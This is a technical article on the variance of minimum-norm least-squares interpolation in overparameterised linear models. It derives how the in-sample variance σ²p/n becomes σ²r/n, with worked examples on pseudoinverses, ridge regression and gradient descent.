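# The variance of minimum-norm interpolation in overparameterised linear models: rank, spectrum and parameter count

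## Least squares, noise and variance: the setting

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of measured features. The weights are the model's parameters, and the usual way to choose them is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the training examples. With fewer parameters than examples, least squares normally has one solution, and there is an exact formula for how much that solution varies with the noise in the labels. A model with more parameters than examples is overparameterised. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit every training label exactly, including the noise, and the standard choice is the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution. Older theory gave good reason to expect such a model to predict badly. The work explaining why it can still predict well appeared mostly between 2018 and 2022, according to the survey by Dar, Muthukumar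 and Baraniuk (2021), *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, and it began with linear regression. Much of the explanation concerns variance, so we cover the older theory of variance first.

Suppose there are n training examples with p features each. Write the features of example i as a vector xᵢ, and stack these vectors as the rows of an n-by-p data matrix X. The n labels form a vector y, and the model assumes

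y = Xθ* + ε.

Here θ* is the unknown vector of p true parameters, and ε is the label noise, made up of n independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The model is linear in the parameters, but the features can be any functions of some raw input. For example, the 2026 text *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes learning the curve tanh from noisy samples with the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of rising degree. Each added parameter adds a term of the next degree while the data stay the same, so it makes sense to ask how the error depends on p.

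Least squares minimises ‖y − Xθ‖², the squared length of the vector of training errors. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXθ̂ = Xᵀy. If the p-by-p matrix XᵀX has an inverse, they have the single solution

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the prediction at an input x is xᵀθ̂.

### Bias and variance of a prediction

Suppose we keep the training inputs fixed and repeatedly redraw the label noise, refitting the model each time and recording its prediction at a chosen input x. The bias at x is the distance from the true value f(x) to the mean of these predictions. The variance at x is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean.

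These two quantities account for all of the error that a choice of model can affect. Split the error of a single prediction f̂(x) into two parts:

f̂(x) − f(x) = [f̂(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f(x)],

where E is the average over redraws. Now square both sides and average. The first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant, so the cross term vanishes, and what remains is the variance plus the squared bias. Predicting a fresh noisy label instead of f(x) adds σ², which no method can remove. This decomposition reached machine learning largely through Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, who illustrate it with two extreme ways of fitting a curve. Someone who joins up the data points has no bias at the training inputs, but the variance there is the full σ², because each prediction is simply the noisy label. Someone who picks a curve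 in advance and ignores the data has no variance at all, and probably a large bias.

### Fixed and random design

The thought experiment above held the inputs fixed, which statisticians call fixed design. In random design, the inputs are drawn at random from a population, and the model is judged on its prediction at a new draw. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, point out that fixed design combines two assumptions, that the training inputs are not random and that the model will predict at exactly those inputs again. Dropping only the first changes very little, and they regard the second as the one that most realistic prediction problems violate.

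Two averages of the variance follow from this. The in-sample variance is the average over the n training inputs,

(1/n) Σᵢ Var(xᵢᵀθ̂),

and the test variance is the average of the same quantity, Var(xᵀθ̂), over new inputs x from the population. In both, the randomness inside Var is the label noise alone. Some authors define variance more broadly. Dar and colleagues redraw the whole training set, inputs as well as labels, so that their variance also includes any movement of the average prediction from one set of inputs to another. For least squares with a correct linear model and an invertible XᵀX that extra part is zero, since the average prediction is xᵀθ* whatever the inputs were. It need not be zero when p exceeds n.

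Fixed design is much easier to analyse, but *The lower tail of random quadratic forms* (2013) cautions that results about it do not indicate how well a model predicts out of sample. This limitation applies to the classical formula below.

### Rank and singular values

Whether XᵀX has an inverse depends on the rank of X, the number of independent directions among its rows. For instance, X might hold three examples with two features each, with rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first two rows are identical, so there are only two independent directions and the rank is 2.

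The singular value decomposition gives the same count and also a size for each direction. The matrix X maps a parameter vector θ to the training predictions Xθ. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in parameter space whose images under X are also perpendicular, and the singular value of a direction is the factor by which X stretches a step along it. In the example, the two directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A unit step along the first changes the predictions by (√2, √2, 0), which has length 2. A unit step along the second changes them by (0, 0, √2), which has length √2. The singular values are therefore 2 and √2, and their squares, 4 and 2, are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

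If the third row is instead (1, 1), all three examples are the same and the rank falls to 1. Raising the first parameter by one and lowering the second by one leaves every training prediction unchanged, so the direction (1, −1)/√2 has singular value zero. The data contain no information about the difference between the two parameters. Every entry of XᵀX is now 3, so it has no inverse.

The rank r of X equals the number of its nonzero singular values. The training inputs span the row space of X, which has dimension r. The remaining p − r dimensions form the null space, along which the parameters can move without changing any training prediction. XᵀX is invertible exactly when r = p, a condition known as full column rank. Since r cannot exceed the number of rows, n, full column rank requires p to be at most n.

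### The classical variance formula

Assume full column rank. Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the least-squares solution gives

θ̂ = θ* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε,

so the prediction at x is the true value xᵀθ* plus a noise term xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The noise term averages to zero, which means the prediction is unbiased. Its variance is its average square, and because the noise entries are independent with variance σ², the average of εεᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix. Hence

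Var(xᵀθ̂) = σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹x = σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

To average this over the training inputs, use the trace, the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. For any p-by-p matrix A, the number xᵀAx equals tr(xxᵀA). The average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training set is XᵀX/n, the sample covariance Σ̂ (for features with mean zero). The in-sample variance is therefore

σ² tr[(XᵀX/n)(XᵀX)⁻¹] = (σ²/n) tr(I_p) = σ²p/n.

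Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, give the same steps in their appendix as a textbook result. The parameter count enters only at the last step, where the data matrix cancels with its inverse. This leaves the p-by-p identity matrix, whose trace is p because it has p ones on its diagonal. The result therefore doesn't depend on any other property of the inputs, including their scale and correlations. With p = 20 and n = 100, the in-sample variance is 0.2σ².

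The three-example matrix can be used to check the formula. Two examples are at (1, 1), where least squares predicts the mean of their labels, with variance σ²/2. The third is at (1, −1), where the prediction is its label, with variance σ². The average variance over the three examples is 2σ²/3, which is σ²p/n for p = 2 and n = 3. At a new input such as (3, −3), however, the variance is 9σ², because the prediction is three times a single noisy label. The inputs cancel out of the formula only when the variance is averaged over the training inputs.

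On new inputs the variance is generally worse. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares with full column rank the test variance, averaged over random training inputs, is never below σ²p/n. For Gaussian inputs and p < n − 1 they calculate the excess exactly:

(σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

For Gaussian inputs, the out-of-sample variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1), compared with σ²p/n in-sample. With n = 100 and 20 parameters, these are about 0.25σ² and 0.2σ², so the distinction hardly matters. With 50 parameters they are 1.02σ² and 0.5σ², and with 90 they are 10σ² and 0.9σ². Neither variance depends on the covariance of the inputs, but for the out-of-sample variance this relies on the Gaussian assumption. In simulations with 50 heavy-tailed features and 100 examples, the excess over the in-sample variance was well above what the formula gives.

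### Why very large models looked hopeless

In the classical formula, each parameter adds σ²/n to the variance, so adding one reduces the expected error only if it lowers the squared bias by more than that. Once the model can represent the true function, the bias is zero and every further parameter increases the expected error, even though the training error keeps falling. For a correct linear model with 20 parameters fitted to 100 examples, the average squared training error is 0.8σ², while the error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1.2σ². The gap is 2σ²p/n, which Mallows' Cp, a standard criterion for choosing between models, adds to the training error as a penalty on parameters. At p = n, the training error reaches zero and the penalty reaches 2σ².

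Geman and colleagues made the general version of the argument for neural networks. They wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." They reasoned that a machine flexible enough to approximate many different functions must also be sensitive to chance features of its training set, and so needs a very large one. They accepted that a network with enough hidden units (the adjustable elements between its input and output) would interpolate the data, and thought this risked high variance. They concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in machine perception, and that faster hardware would not help.

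The evidence was mixed, however. They trained several methods on sets of 200 handwritten digits, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random, and measured bias and variance on 600 others. Nearest neighbours and kernel regression, two classical methods that predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples, showed a clear tradeoff. For neural networks, the variance dipped at the largest sizes. They attributed this to convergence problems and early stopping, and maintained their claim. The largest network had 24 hidden units and, by their description of the architecture, about 6,400 weights for 200 training images, so it was far into the overparameterised range. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, emphasises the dip and also points out a logical gap in the argument, since the error being a sum of squared bias and variance does not imply that one must rise when the other falls.

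The claim nevertheless fitted what statisticians already believed. Neal traces the idea of a tradeoff back to at least 1952 and finds it in most standard machine learning textbooks. Curth (2024) argues in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that many of these intuitions came from fixed design, where the calculation above is exact. Extrapolating σ²p/n to a model with 10,000 parameters and 100 examples would give a variance of 100σ².

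But the derivation does not extend to models where p exceeds n, because it requires the inverse of XᵀX, which does not exist in that case. With 10,000 parameters and 100 examples, XᵀX is a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix of rank at most 100. At least 9,900 independent directions in parameter space have no effect on any training prediction, so the normal equations have infinitely many solutions. Geman and colleagues had noticed that many polynomials fit the data when the degree exceeds the number of data points, and that the one found may depend on the algorithm and its starting point. The old formula therefore gives no variance for such models until someone specifies which solution to take.

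## The minimum-norm solution and the pseudoinverse

When least squares has infinitely many solutions, the usual choice is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm ‖θ‖. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) define it as the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖² among all those that minimise the training error ‖y − Xθ‖². This definition does not require interpolation, so it applies to any data matrix, including one for which no parameter vector fits all the labels. If X has full column rank, only one θ minimises the training error, so the minimum-norm solution is the ordinary least squares solution.

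Suppose there are two training examples and three parameters. The inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the labels are 1 and 2. A parameter vector fits both labels if θ₁ + θ₃ = 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 2. One solution is (0, 1, 1). Adding (1, 1, −1) leaves both sums unchanged, so (1, 2, 0) is another, and the full set consists of the vectors

(c, 1 + c, 1 − c)

for every number c. The squared norm is 2 + 3c², which is smallest at c = 0. The minimum-norm solution is therefore (0, 1, 1), with squared norm 2, while (1, 2, 0) has squared norm 5.

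Both solutions have zero training error, but they can make different predictions at other inputs. At (1, 0, 0) the minimum-norm solution predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. At (1, 1, 0) the predictions are 1 and 3. At (1, 1, 2), which is the sum of the two training inputs, both predict 3. Their predictions at an input x differ by x₁ + x₂ − x₃, so they agree only where this is zero.

### What the data determine

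As in the example, any two least-squares solutions for any X differ by a vector in the null space of X. Let θ and θ′ be two such solutions, and let d = θ − θ′. Both solutions satisfy the normal equations, so XᵀXd = 0. Multiplying by dᵀ gives ‖Xd‖² = 0, hence Xd = 0. Conversely, adding a null-space vector to a solution leaves Xθ unchanged, so the result is still a solution.

The condition Xd = 0 means that d is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to the whole row space. Every parameter vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part at right angles to it:

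θ = θ_row + θ_null, with ‖θ‖² = ‖θ_row‖² + ‖θ_null‖².

Any two solutions differ only by a null-space vector, so all solutions share the same θ_row, while θ_null can be any vector in the null space. The norm is smallest when θ_null = 0, and only one solution has this property.

In the example, the row space is the plane of vectors whose third entry is the sum of the first two. The solutions form a line perpendicular to that plane, crossing it at (0, 1, 1). *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) includes a drawing of this case, with three parameters and two examples.

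Setting θ_null to zero is a convention, and the data do not support it over any other value. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica call the null-space part of the true parameters θ* unidentifiable, because it has no effect on the training labels. If θ* were (1, 2, 0) and the labels had no noise, the minimum-norm solution would still be (0, 1, 1) and would predict the wrong value at (1, 0, 0).

The choice also depends on the units of the features. Suppose someone records the third feature in units half the size, so that the training inputs become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The minimum-norm solution is now (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). It fits both labels, but at (1, 0, 0), an input the change of units does not affect, it predicts −1/3 instead of 0. Ordinary least squares with full column rank gives the same predictions in any units.

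### Constructing the pseudoinverse

The singular value decomposition gives an explicit formula for the minimum-norm solution. It writes the data matrix as

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where s₁, …, s_r are the nonzero singular values. The vectors v₁, …, v_r are perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space. The vectors u₁, …, u_r are perpendicular unit vectors in the n-dimensional space of label vectors. A unit step along v_k in parameter space moves the training predictions a distance s_k along u_k.

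To go from labels back to parameters, reverse this. Measure the component of y along u_k, divide it by s_k, and move that far along v_k. Along the p − r null-space directions there is nothing to reverse, so the pseudoinverse leaves the parameters at zero there:

X⁺ = (1/s₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/s_r)v_r u_rᵀ.

The minimum-norm solution is X⁺y. It is a combination of v₁, …, v_r, so it lies in the row space. Its training predictions, XX⁺y, are the sum of the components of y along u₁, …, u_r. No parameter vector can produce predictions closer to y, so X⁺y also minimises the training error. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses this form because it shows the effect of each singular value separately.

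For the two-example matrix the singular values are √3 and 1:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | √3 | 1 |
| Direction in label space | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Direction in parameter space | (1, 1, 2)/√6 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 |
| Component of y = (1, 2) | 3/√2 | −1/√2 |
| Contribution to X⁺y | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (−1/2, 1/2, 0) |

The two contributions add up to (0, 1, 1), as before.

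A singular value of 0.001 multiplies the corresponding component of the labels, including its noise, by 1,000, while a singular value of exactly zero contributes nothing to the solution. A tiny change in the inputs can therefore change the solution enormously. McKelvey points out that the error from noise can become arbitrarily large as the smallest nonzero singular value approaches zero, unless the test input is perpendicular to the corresponding singular direction.

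The product X⁺X projects a parameter vector onto the row space, and I − X⁺X projects it onto the null space. Mattsson and colleagues use the second projection to write every least-squares solution in one formula,

θ = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)z,

where z can be any vector of p numbers. The minimum-norm solution is the case z = 0.

Two other forms are common. The first is

X⁺y = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy,

which is the classical formula with the inverse replaced by a pseudoinverse. To check it, note that XᵀX has the same directions v_k with eigenvalues s_k². Its pseudoinverse divides by s_k², Xᵀ multiplies by s_k, and the net effect is division by s_k. The second form holds at full row rank, meaning r = n:

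X⁺y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The second form inverts an n-by-n matrix, which is only 100-by-100 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 100 examples. It also expresses the solution as a weighted sum of the training inputs, with weights (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In the example, XXᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the weights are 0 and 1, and the solution is the second training input.

### The limit of ridge regression

Ridge regression is another way to get a unique answer. It adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared training error, with λ > 0, and its solution is

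θ̂_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The matrix XᵀX + λI is invertible for any λ > 0, because the ridge penalty raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by λ, including those that were zero. Along each v_k with s_k > 0, the ridge solution multiplies the label component by s_k/(s_k² + λ), which approaches the pseudoinverse's factor of 1/s_k as λ goes to zero.

Xᵀy is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in the null space of X. The ridge solution is therefore exactly zero along null-space directions for every positive λ, even though the inverse multiplies any component along them by 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The limit of the ridge solution is thus X⁺y, which is why Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) also call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless" least squares in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

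With λ = 1, the ridge solution in the example is (0.125, 0.625, 0.75), which predicts 0.875 and 1.375 for labels of 1 and 2. With λ = 0.01, it is about (0.003, 0.993, 0.997), which predicts 1.000 and 1.990. Ridge regression does not interpolate exactly, because any positive penalty multiplies each fitted component of the labels by s_k²/(s_k² + λ), which is less than 1.

### Why gradient descent finds it

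Gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, reaches the same solution without any instruction to keep the norm small. It starts from some parameter vector and repeatedly moves a short distance in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For least squares, each step replaces θ by

θ + tXᵀ(y − Xθ),

where t is the step size. Hastie and colleagues prove that if the starting point is zero and t is at most 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the parameters converge to the minimum-norm solution.

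Each update is Xᵀ times the vector of current training errors, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it lies in the row space. The parameters start at zero, which is also in the row space, so they never leave it. The step-size condition ensures that they converge to a least-squares solution. This solution must also be in the row space, and the only least-squares solution there is the minimum-norm one.

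Subtracting X⁺y from both sides of the update shows that each step multiplies the remaining error along v_k by 1 − ts_k². If the step size t is at most 1/λ_max, this factor is at least 0 and less than 1 for every nonzero singular value, so the error shrinks to zero. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* extends the range to any positive step size below 2/λ_max, where some factors may be negative but all have absolute value less than 1.

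In the example, λ_max is 3. With t = 1/3, the first step from zero goes to (1/3, 2/3, 1). This fits the first direction exactly, and each later step reduces the remaining distance along the second by a third. After ten steps the parameters are about (0.009, 0.991, 1). At every step the third parameter equals the sum of the first two, which is the condition for being in the row space.

Directions with small singular values take the longest to fit. Stopping early leaves them only partly fitted, much as a ridge penalty does, and Hastie and colleagues note that the two methods are closely connected.

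### Other starting points and other optimisers

If gradient descent starts from θ₀ instead of zero, the updates still lie in the row space, so nothing ever changes the null-space part of θ₀. Training ends at

X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)θ₀.

For instance, the null-space part of (3, 0, 0) is (1, 1, −1), so gradient descent started at (3, 0, 0) ends at (1, 2, 0), the longer of the two solutions compared above. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) states the general rule for linear regression, which is that gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point. The minimum-norm solution is the one closest to zero. When the starting point is random, as is usual for neural networks, its null-space part adds variance that does not come from the label noise.

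Gradient descent can reach any interpolator from a suitable start, and the minimum-norm solution, which it reaches from zero, is not always the most accurate. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* tests this in simulations with 20 examples and 60 independent Gaussian features, some much more important than others. Every parameter started at zero except one, which was set using a regression of the labels on its feature alone. The final model predicted better than the minimum-norm solution when that feature was important, because its bias was lower, and worse when the feature was unimportant. The paper also proves that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, no start computed linearly from the labels gives a lower test variance than starting from zero. Choosing a good start therefore requires some knowledge of which features matter, which the minimum-norm rule does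 not use.

The row-space argument also covers stochastic gradient descent, because each update, computed from one example or a small batch, is still a weighted sum of training inputs. *Fit without fear* (2021) adds that the initial weights need not be zero, provided they lie in the span of the training inputs.

Unlike gradient descent, the popular optimisers Adam and Adagrad scale each parameter's update separately, which can take the parameters out of the row space. In the example, the first gradient descent step from zero is along (1, 2, 3), which is in the row space, but Adam's first step moves each parameter by essentially the same amount, along (1, 1, 1), which is outside it. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020) conclude in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* that the usual versions of these methods are not guaranteed to reach the minimum-norm solution. For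 linear regression, they propose projecting the final parameters onto the row space, which removes the null-space part without changing any training prediction.

Minimising a different norm generally selects a different interpolator. For example, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) explain in *Compressive Sensing* why minimising the sum of absolute values favours solutions with many zeros.

### When the solution fits every label

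The training predictions XX⁺y are the projection of y onto the span of u₁, …, u_r, an r-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of label vectors. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits any labels exactly if r = n, but only labels that lie in the subspace if r < n. Having more parameters than examples does not guarantee an exact fit, because r can still be less than n.

This condition matters only when the labels are noisy. Under the linear model, noiseless labels equal Xθ*, so they always lie in the column space of X, and least squares fits them exactly at any rank. Independent Gaussian noise moves the labels in all n directions. When r < n, the noisy labels therefore fall outside the column space with probability one, and no choice of parameters fits them all.

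The simplest obstacle to an exact fit is a repeated input. If two examples have identical features but labels 1 and 2, every linear model makes the same prediction for both, however many parameters it has. The minimum-norm solution predicts 1.5 for each if their shared input is linearly independent of the others. Centring the features, by subtracting each one's training average, also limits the rank r to at most n − 1, because the n rows then sum to zero. Centring the labels too makes an exact fit possible again, because they then also sum to zero.

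Hastie and colleagues describe full row rank as the generic case when there are more features than examples (p > n), and Bartlett and colleagues assume a slightly stronger condition that guarantees it. If the inputs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian with an invertible covariance, the rank r equals the smaller of n and p with probability one, so the model first interpolates at p = n. But if 10,000 features are all linear combinations of the same 50 measurements, the rank is at most 50 and the model cannot fit 100 noisy labels exactly. Adding another 10,000 combinations of those measurements would double the parameter count without raising that limit.

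## How rank replaces parameter count in the variance formula

The classical in-sample variance, σ²p/n, applies only when XᵀX is invertible. Neal and colleagues extend the calculation to models with more parameters than examples by using the pseudoinverse. The in-sample variance becomes σ²r/n, with the rank r of the data matrix replacing the parameter count p. Since r cannot exceed n, this variance is at most σ². Extrapolating the classical formula to a model with 10,000 parameters and 100 examples would give 100σ².

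The result is part of Proposition 1 in their paper, which also allows for random starting parameters. We first consider the case where gradient descent starts at zero, so that it ends at X⁺y and label noise is the only source of variance.

### The derivation

Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the minimum-norm solution gives

θ̂ = X⁺y = X⁺Xθ* + X⁺ε.

The term X⁺Xθ* is the projection of the true parameters onto the row space. It stays the same across redraws of the label noise, so all the variance comes from X⁺ε. The average of εεᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix, so the covariance matrix of the estimate is

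Cov(θ̂) = σ²X⁺(X⁺)ᵀ = σ²(XᵀX)⁺.

The second equality follows from the singular value decomposition, which gives X⁺(X⁺)ᵀ = Σ_k v_k v_kᵀ/s_k², the pseudoinverse of XᵀX.

The variance of the prediction at an input x is therefore

Var(xᵀθ̂) = σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x = σ² tr[xxᵀ(XᵀX)⁺].

Averaging over the training inputs turns xxᵀ into XᵀX/n, which gives

(σ²/n) tr[XᵀX(XᵀX)⁺].

Along each row-space direction v_k, the matrix XᵀX multiplies by s_k² and its pseudoinverse divides by s_k². Along the null-space directions both give zero. The product is therefore the projection onto the row space, which has r eigenvalues equal to 1 and p − r equal to 0. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the in-sample variance is

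σ²r/n.

The classical derivation has the same steps:

| | Full column rank (r = p) | Any rank |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy | (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy |
| Average estimate | θ* | X⁺Xθ* |
| Covariance of the estimate | σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ | σ²(XᵀX)⁺ |
| Matrix inside the trace | XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹, the identity | XᵀX(XᵀX)⁺, a projection |
| Trace | p | r |
| In-sample variance | σ²p/n | σ²r/n |

Rank replaces parameter count when the matrices inside the trace cancel. If the matrix is invertible, multiplying it by its inverse gives the identity, which has an eigenvalue of 1 for every parameter and therefore trace p. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse instead gives a projection that has an eigenvalue of 1 only for each direction the data span, so its trace is r. When r = p, the projection is the identity and the two columns agree.

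The average estimate also differs, because the minimum-norm solution omits the null-space part of θ*. This can bias predictions at new inputs, though not at the training inputs. It does not affect the variance, which measures only spread around the average.

Neal and colleagues write the projection in the coordinates v₁, …, v_p, where it is a diagonal matrix with r ones followed by zeros. In the original coordinates it is usually not diagonal. In the earlier example with training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the projection has rows (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Each of the three parameters contributes 2/3 to the trace, so the trace is 2, which equals the rank.

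### An ordinary regression on r features

The same formula follows more quickly from a result in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023). The paper proves that when X has rank n, the minimum-norm solution makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, which are the components v₁ᵀx, …, v_nᵀx of an input x along the row-space directions. The same argument works at any rank r, with r new features instead of n. The matrix of these r features has full column rank, so the classical formula applies and gives σ²r/n.

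The new features depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Curth and colleagues therefore describe the minimum-norm solution for p > n as a model of fixed size n, fitted to a set of features that becomes richer as p grows.

The formula also has a geometric explanation. The noise vector ε has an expected squared length of nσ², with σ² in each of n perpendicular directions. The training predictions are the projection of y onto an r-dimensional subspace, so they contain rσ² of the noise, and the training errors contain the remaining (n − r)σ². If the linear model is correct, the expected mean squared error is σ²(1 − r/n) on the training labels and σ²(1 + r/n) on fresh labels at the same inputs. The difference is 2σ²r/n, which is the Mallows' Cp penalty with r in place of p.

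The number of parameters affects the variance only through the rank. For continuously distributed inputs, r is normally the smaller of n and p, so the in-sample variance is σ²p/n up to p = n and σ² from then on. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows this by plotting degrees of freedom, a classical measure of model complexity, for 100 examples and between 1 and 300 features. To calculate degrees of freedom, we sum the covariance between each training label and its own prediction, then divide by σ². For the minimum-norm solution, degrees of freedom equal r, so the plot rises in a straight line to 100 and then stays there.

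### Copying columns and copying rows

Suppose we duplicate every feature, so that the data matrix has 2p columns but the same rank. Let a and b be the weight vectors on the two copies. Predictions depend only on the sum a + b, and for a given sum the squared norm ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² is smallest when a = b. The minimum-norm solution therefore puts half of each original weight on each copy. Predictions at both training and new inputs stay the same, and so do their variances.

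For instance, with 100 examples and 20 linearly independent features, the in-sample variance is 0.2σ². Entering each feature 500 times gives an overparameterised model with 10,000 parameters, but its in-sample variance is still 0.2σ².

The predictions stay the same at every input only because every feature is copied the same number of times. Entering just one feature four times has the same effect as doubling its scale. The rank and the training predictions stay the same, but predictions at new inputs can change, as they did in the earlier change of units.

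Copying a row instead lowers the in-sample variance. Suppose we keep the original three features and record the input (1, 0, 1) a second time, with a new label. There are now three examples and three parameters, but the rank is still 2, so the in-sample variance falls from σ² to 2σ²/3. As in the earlier matrix with two equal rows, the variance is σ²/2 at the repeated input and σ² at the other. More generally, r linearly independent inputs with k labels each give n = rk and an in-sample variance of σ²/k, which is the variance of the mean of k labels.

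The lower variance comes with the loss of an exact fit. When the two labels at the repeated input conflict, X⁺y is still the minimum-norm least-squares solution, but it does not interpolate the data. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines its estimator as the shortest vector that fits every label, so when X lacks full row rank, the paper uses the pseudoinverse formula only if such a vector exists. Its main results avoid the problem by assuming Gaussian inputs whose covariance has rank at least n.

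This example depends on the two rows being exactly equal. If the second recording is (1, 0, 1.001), the rank is 3, the model fits all three labels, and the in-sample variance is σ². If the labels are 1 and 3 at the two nearly identical inputs and 2 at (0, 1, 1), the only weight vector that fits them is (−1999, −1998, 2000). A matrix with three perpendicular rows also has rank 3, so the two matrices can't be distinguished by rank.

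### Which premises the formula needs

The derivation assumed a correct linear model, independent noise of equal variance, a fixed data matrix, the minimum-norm solution, and an average over the training inputs. Only the last is essential, although the noise assumption matters when r < n.

The variance formula does not require the linear model to be correct. If Xθ* is replaced by any fixed vector f of true values, the solution becomes X⁺f + X⁺ε, and the noise term is unchanged. A wrong model can have a large bias at the training inputs, because f may lie outside the column space of X, but the variance is still σ²r/n. In the plot by Patil and colleagues, for example, the true function is nonlinear in the features.

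**Independent noise of equal variance.** Independence is more than the proof requires, since it uses only the fact that the errors are uncorrelated. If they are correlated or have unequal variances, let Ω be their covariance matrix. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, start from the general form of the estimate's covariance, which is X⁺Ω(X⁺)ᵀ. Averaging over the training inputs as before gives

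(1/n) tr(XX⁺Ω).

When r = n, XX⁺ is the identity and the in-sample variance is the average noise variance, whatever the correlations. When r < n, it depends on how much of the noise variance lies in the column space of X. In the copied-row example, suppose that all three errors have variance σ² and that the two at the repeated input have correlation ρ. The in-sample variance is then (2 + ρ)σ²/3. It equals σ² if the two errors are always identical (ρ = 1), because averaging them does not reduce their variance. It falls to σ²/3 if they always cancel (ρ = −1).

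For some random inputs, this dependence disappears on average. If multiplying X on the left by any n × n rotation matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, as when the examples are independent draws from a mean-zero Gaussian, then all directions in label space are equivalent. The average of XX⁺ is therefore r/n times the identity, and the expected in-sample variance is r/n times the average noise variance. Lee and Lee prove a similar result for new inputs when p > n, where the expected variance also depends on the noise variances only through their average.

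Lee and Lee illustrate the result with wage data from the 2018 American Community Survey, using 1,415 training examples and models with 209 to 2,182 features. They added artificial noise to the training labels and varied how much of it was shared within clusters, keeping its total variance constant. The errors were almost identical across these settings, especially for p > n. The features, which were indicators for age, degree and field of study and their interactions, do not satisfy the rotation condition. This suggests that the result holds beyond the theorem's conditions, as Lee and Lee expect, though they leave a proof to future work.

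The formula σ²r/n treats the data matrix X as fixed. If the inputs are random, it holds for each draw of X, and averaging over draws gives σ²E[r]/n. For continuous inputs, the rank is the same in almost every draw, so the average is still σ²r/n. If variance were defined over redrawn inputs as well as noise, it would also include the variation in the average prediction, xᵀX⁺Xθ*, between draws of X.

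All least-squares solutions, including the minimum-norm one, give the same training predictions, XX⁺y, so the in-sample variance is σ²r/n whichever solution is chosen.

The rank formula depends on the solution minimising the training error exactly. A ridge penalty lowers the variance without changing the rank, because it multiplies the component of the labels along u_k by s_k²/(s_k² + λ). For the original two-example matrix, whose squared singular values are 3 and 1, a penalty of λ = 1 gives factors of 3/4 and 1/2. The in-sample variance is then σ²(9/16 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.41σ², instead of σ².

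The formula σ²r/n gives the variance averaged over the training inputs. Without this premise, XᵀX no longer cancels and the singular values stay in the formula. Even reweighting the training inputs can change the result. In the copied-row example, the average variance is 3σ²/4 instead of 2σ²/3 if (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are equally common in the test set. At inputs outside the training set, the variance can be far larger or smaller than σ²r/n.

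### Why the formula cannot rank interpolators

A linear model that can fit any set of n labels has r = n, so its in-sample variance is exactly σ². This also follows without the derivation above, because each training prediction equals its noisy label.

The same is true of nonlinear interpolators. Curth notes that every interpolator has zero bias and variance σ² at the training inputs, so its error on fresh labels there is 2σ², however many parameters it has. She illustrated this by fitting linear regressions to 100 examples, with noise of standard deviation 1/2 and a true function that used only the first 50 features. Beyond 100 features, the in-sample error stayed at 2σ², or 0.5, while the error on new inputs kept changing.

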